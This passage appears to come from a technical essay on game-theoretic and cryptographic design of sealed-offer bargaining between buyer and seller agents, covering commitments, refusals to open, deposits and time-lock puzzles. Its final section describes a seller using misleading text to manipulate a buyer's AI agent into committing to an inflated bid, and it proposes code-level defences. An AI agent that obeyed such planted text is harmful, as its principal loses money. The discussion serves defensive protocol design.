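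The buyer and seller trade when v exceeds c by at least 1/4, which happens with probability 9/32. A buyer with value v above 1/4 expects a gain of (v − 1/4)²/2. Averaged over all values, this is 9/128, or $7,031, and the seller expects the same. Their combined gain is 9/64, which is 84% of the 1/6 they would get by trading whenever the machine is worth more to the buyer than to the seller. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that no equilibrium of any bargaining game gives a higher combined gain for these values and costs, as long as both sides are free to stay out and nobody subsidises them.

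The same rules also have worse equilibria. In one, buyers bid 1/2 if the machine is worth at least that much to them and 0 otherwise, while sellers ask 1/2 if their cost is no higher than that and 1 otherwise. Neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, but together they gain only 1/8 on average. The agents' owners therefore have to make sure that both agents play the same equilibrium.

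### Replacing the envelopes with commitments

In the real game, each agent sends a commitment to its offer before a deadline. The seller's agent then opens the ask, the buyer's agent opens the bid, and a program computes the price.

What would it be worth to the buyer to read the ask before committing? He would bid exactly the ask whenever the machine was worth that much to him, and pay that price. For a given ask a, his expected gain is (1 − a)²/2. Costs up to 3/4 contribute 13/128 to the average and higher costs contribute 1/384, for a total of 5/48. He expects 9/128 if he plays honestly, so reading the ask is worth

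5/48 − 9/128 = 13/384,

which is about 0.034, or $3,385.

An attack that succeeds with probability δ, whatever the ask, gains him 13δ/384 on average. For a single guess at a 128-bit key, the average gain is $10⁻³⁵. Under the profitability test described earlier, even an exhaustive search would cost far more than it gained.

The tiny gain still rules out an exact Nash equilibrium. But because the payoffs are bounded, the equilibrium carries over as a computational Nash equilibrium by the theorem of Halpern and colleagues, and as a pseudo-Nash equilibrium by that of Psomas and colleagues. However, digital offers have to be rounded, say to whole cents, which leaves each side less than a cent to gain by adjusting its offer. A strict proof would have to start from an exact equilibrium of the rounded game, because pseudo-Nash equilibrium allows no gain at all in a fixed game.

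The security proof also has to rule out the copying trick described earlier. If the buyer's agent can send back the seller's commitment as its own, the bid equals the ask, and the buyer pays the ask. The agent still opens its commitment on time, and the expected gain of a buyer with value 1 rises from 9/32 to 13/32, a difference of $12,500.

A program that rejects exact copies doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, Ferreira and Weinberg (2020) describe a scheme in which anyone can turn a commitment to a number into a commitment to that number plus 2, without knowing the number. They recommend combining the scheme with digital signatures to prevent this.

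### Refusing to open

Messages sometimes get lost. Suppose the program therefore treats a completed round as final but lets the agents start again if an opening fails to arrive. The buyer can use this rule as follows:

1. His agent commits to the honest bid of $55,000.
2. The seller's agent opens its ask of $45,000.
3. The buyer's agent doesn't open the bid, which would have led to a price of $50,000.
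4. In a new round, it offers $45,000. The seller accepts because she has already offered to sell at that price.

The buyer saves $5,000. The trick also works when his bid would have lost. If the ask had been $61,000, the honest result would have been no trade, but by refusing to open he could buy the machine for $61,000 and gain $9,000.

He always gets the same result as he would by reading the ask early, so his average gain is again 13/384, or $3,385 per bargain. Lower prices contribute 9/384, and trades that would otherwise not have taken place contribute 4/384. This time he doesn't have to break any cryptography, so his gain is the same however long the keys are.

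| Equilibrium concept | Buyer may try to break the commitment | Buyer may refuse to open and start again |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Fails | Fails |
| ε-Nash | Holds if ε is at least 13δ/384 | Fails if ε is below 13/384 |
| Computational Nash | Holds | Fails |
| Pseudo-Nash | Holds | Fails |

The error is in the ideal game, which assumed that both offers would be opened. A commitment prevents the buyer from opening a different bid, but the buyer can still refuse to open any bid. Such refusals were a known problem in sealed-bid auctions by 2008, when Bradford, Park and colleagues published *Protocol completion incentive problems in cryptographic Vickrey auctions*.

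The ideal game reveals the problem only if it includes both a "refuse" move and what happens after a refusal, which here is a second round with the ask already known. If refusing ended the bargain, the buyer would get nothing, and opening an honest bid is never worse than that, so the problem wouldn't appear.

### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit that the buyer loses by not opening can remove the incentive, as discussed earlier for protocols that players can abort. It has to exceed the most he could gain from refusing in any single bargain:

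- If his bid b is at least the ask a, refusing lowers the price from (a + b)/2 to a and saves him (b − a)/2. Since b is at most 3/4 and a is at least 1/4, he saves at most 1/4.
- If his bid is below the ask, refusing gains him v − a, which is less than v − b = v/3 − 1/12. This is also at most 1/4.

Any deposit above 1/4, or $25,000, is therefore enough. The deposit has to be much larger than the average gain of $3,385 because the buyer decides after seeing the ask, when he knows exactly how much he would gain.

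Ferreira and Weinberg use a similar penalty against a dishonest auctioneer who submits fake bids and opens only the useful ones. In their example, the only real bidder values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. The auctioneer commits to a fake bid of 2, opens it only if the real bid is also 2, and earns 1.5 on average instead of 1. A fine of 1 for an unopened bid, paid to the winner, makes this unprofitable. If values have an upper limit, a fine above that limit is always enough. For some distributions without a limit, no fine is large enough, so the $100,000 ceiling assumed in the machine example matters.

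The $25,000 figure also assumes that the seller won't go below an ask she has revealed. But her ask reveals her cost: a buyer who sees $45,000 can infer that her cost is $30,000. If she would rather sell for slightly more than $30,000 than not sell, he can offer that in the second round. In the extreme case, with v = 1 and c = 0, he would pay almost nothing instead of 1/2, which is $50,000. A deposit above $50,000 therefore covers every second round in which the seller does not sell at a loss.

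No deposit helps if the agents can continue bargaining after a completed round. The buyer could bid 0, open the bid properly, get his deposit back, and then offer the seller's revealed ask. Declaring a round final in the program doesn't stop the two firms from contacting each other the next day.

One remedy is to reveal less when there is no trade. In *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023), a seller commits to a hidden price, and the buyer then discloses her value. If the price is higher, the seller proves this without revealing anything else about it. With such a proof, a buyer who bid 0 would learn only that the ask was above 0. But the seller still learns the buyer's bid, so a seller could deliberately ask for too much and then offer to sell at that bid.

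### A seller who foresees the trick

Suppose there is no deposit and the seller knows the buyer will refuse to open. If she can hold to her ask, opening it amounts to posting a fixed price. Her expected gain is (a − c)(1 − a), which is highest at a = (1 + c)/2. If her cost is $20,000, she asks $60,000 instead of $38,333.

| | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both open their offers | $7,031 | $7,031 |
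| Buyer refuses, seller is unprepared | $10,417 | $5,469 |
| Buyer refuses, seller foresees it | $4,167 | $8,333 |

In the second row, the buyer and seller together get more than Myerson and Satterthwaite's maximum, which is possible only because the seller isn't playing a best response. Once she adjusts, the total falls to 1/8 and the buyer is worse off than if he had never been able to refuse. A buyer who expects to meet well-prepared sellers therefore benefits from a rule that would take his deposit if he refused, and the seller may prefer not to have that rule.

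If the seller can't hold to her ask, raising it in this way doesn't help, because the buyer can still infer her cost. She then has a reason to name the same ask whatever her cost is, or to insist that the buyer open first. The game is symmetric, so a seller who opens second can do the same to the buyer, and both sides need to post deposits.

### Lost messages

The program can't distinguish a refusal from an opening that got lost. If 1% of honest openings fail to arrive, a $25,000 deposit costs an honest buyer $250 per bargain on average. A buyer who values the machine at $30,000 expects to gain only $125, so he would stay out, as would any other buyer who values it below about $32,100. The remaining players would have to recalculate their offers. Allowing three attempts reduces the expected loss to 2.5 cents if the failures are independent, but not if the network is down for the whole period.

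Someone may also block a message deliberately. Li, Tang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Sealed-bid Auctions on Blockchain with Timed Commitment Outsourcing* that miners could keep a bidder's opening off the blockchain. If the seller receives forfeited deposits, she could pay a miner to do this and collect $25,000. Burning the deposit instead removes that motive.

The alternative is a commitment that others can force open by solving a time-lock puzzle. Li and colleagues combine all the bids into one puzzle and have outside solvers compete to open it. In their illustration, a machine that performs 100 million squarings per second rents for $0.32 an hour, so a puzzle of ten trillion squarings takes 28 hours and costs about $8.90 to solve. The buyer loses nothing if his message fails to arrive, because the program still gets his bid.

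The scheme needs a trusted setup. Anyone who kept its secret primes could open every offer immediately, so neither the buyer nor the seller should generate them.

Forced opening reveals the bid but doesn't make the buyer pay, so he also has to lock up money in advance. *Cross-Chain Sealed-Bid Auctions Using Confidential Compute Blockchains* (2025) notes that one auction system with forced opening publicly reveals an upper limit on the bids. In the machine example, every buyer can lock up $75,000, the highest equilibrium bid, without revealing anything about his value.

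### An agent tricked into a high bid

A deposit can make manipulation more expensive for the victim. Suppose a buyer values the machine at $40,000, so his agent should bid $35,000. The seller sends a misleading text that persuades the agent to commit to $75,000, then asks for the same amount. If the bid is opened, the buyer loses $35,000, because he pays $75,000 for a machine worth $40,000 to him. He could refuse to open it and lose nothing if there were no deposit, but with a deposit, refusing costs him $25,000. If opening is forced and his funds are locked, he loses the full $35,000.

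The rules in *Who Should Know What?* prevent such losses by making any bid above the buyer's own value invalid. Ordinary code can go further and calculate the bid, because the equilibrium strategy is a formula whose only input is that value. The buyer has to supply the value before the agent reads anything the seller has written. Otherwise, the seller can use the same misleading text to try to change the value instead of the bid.
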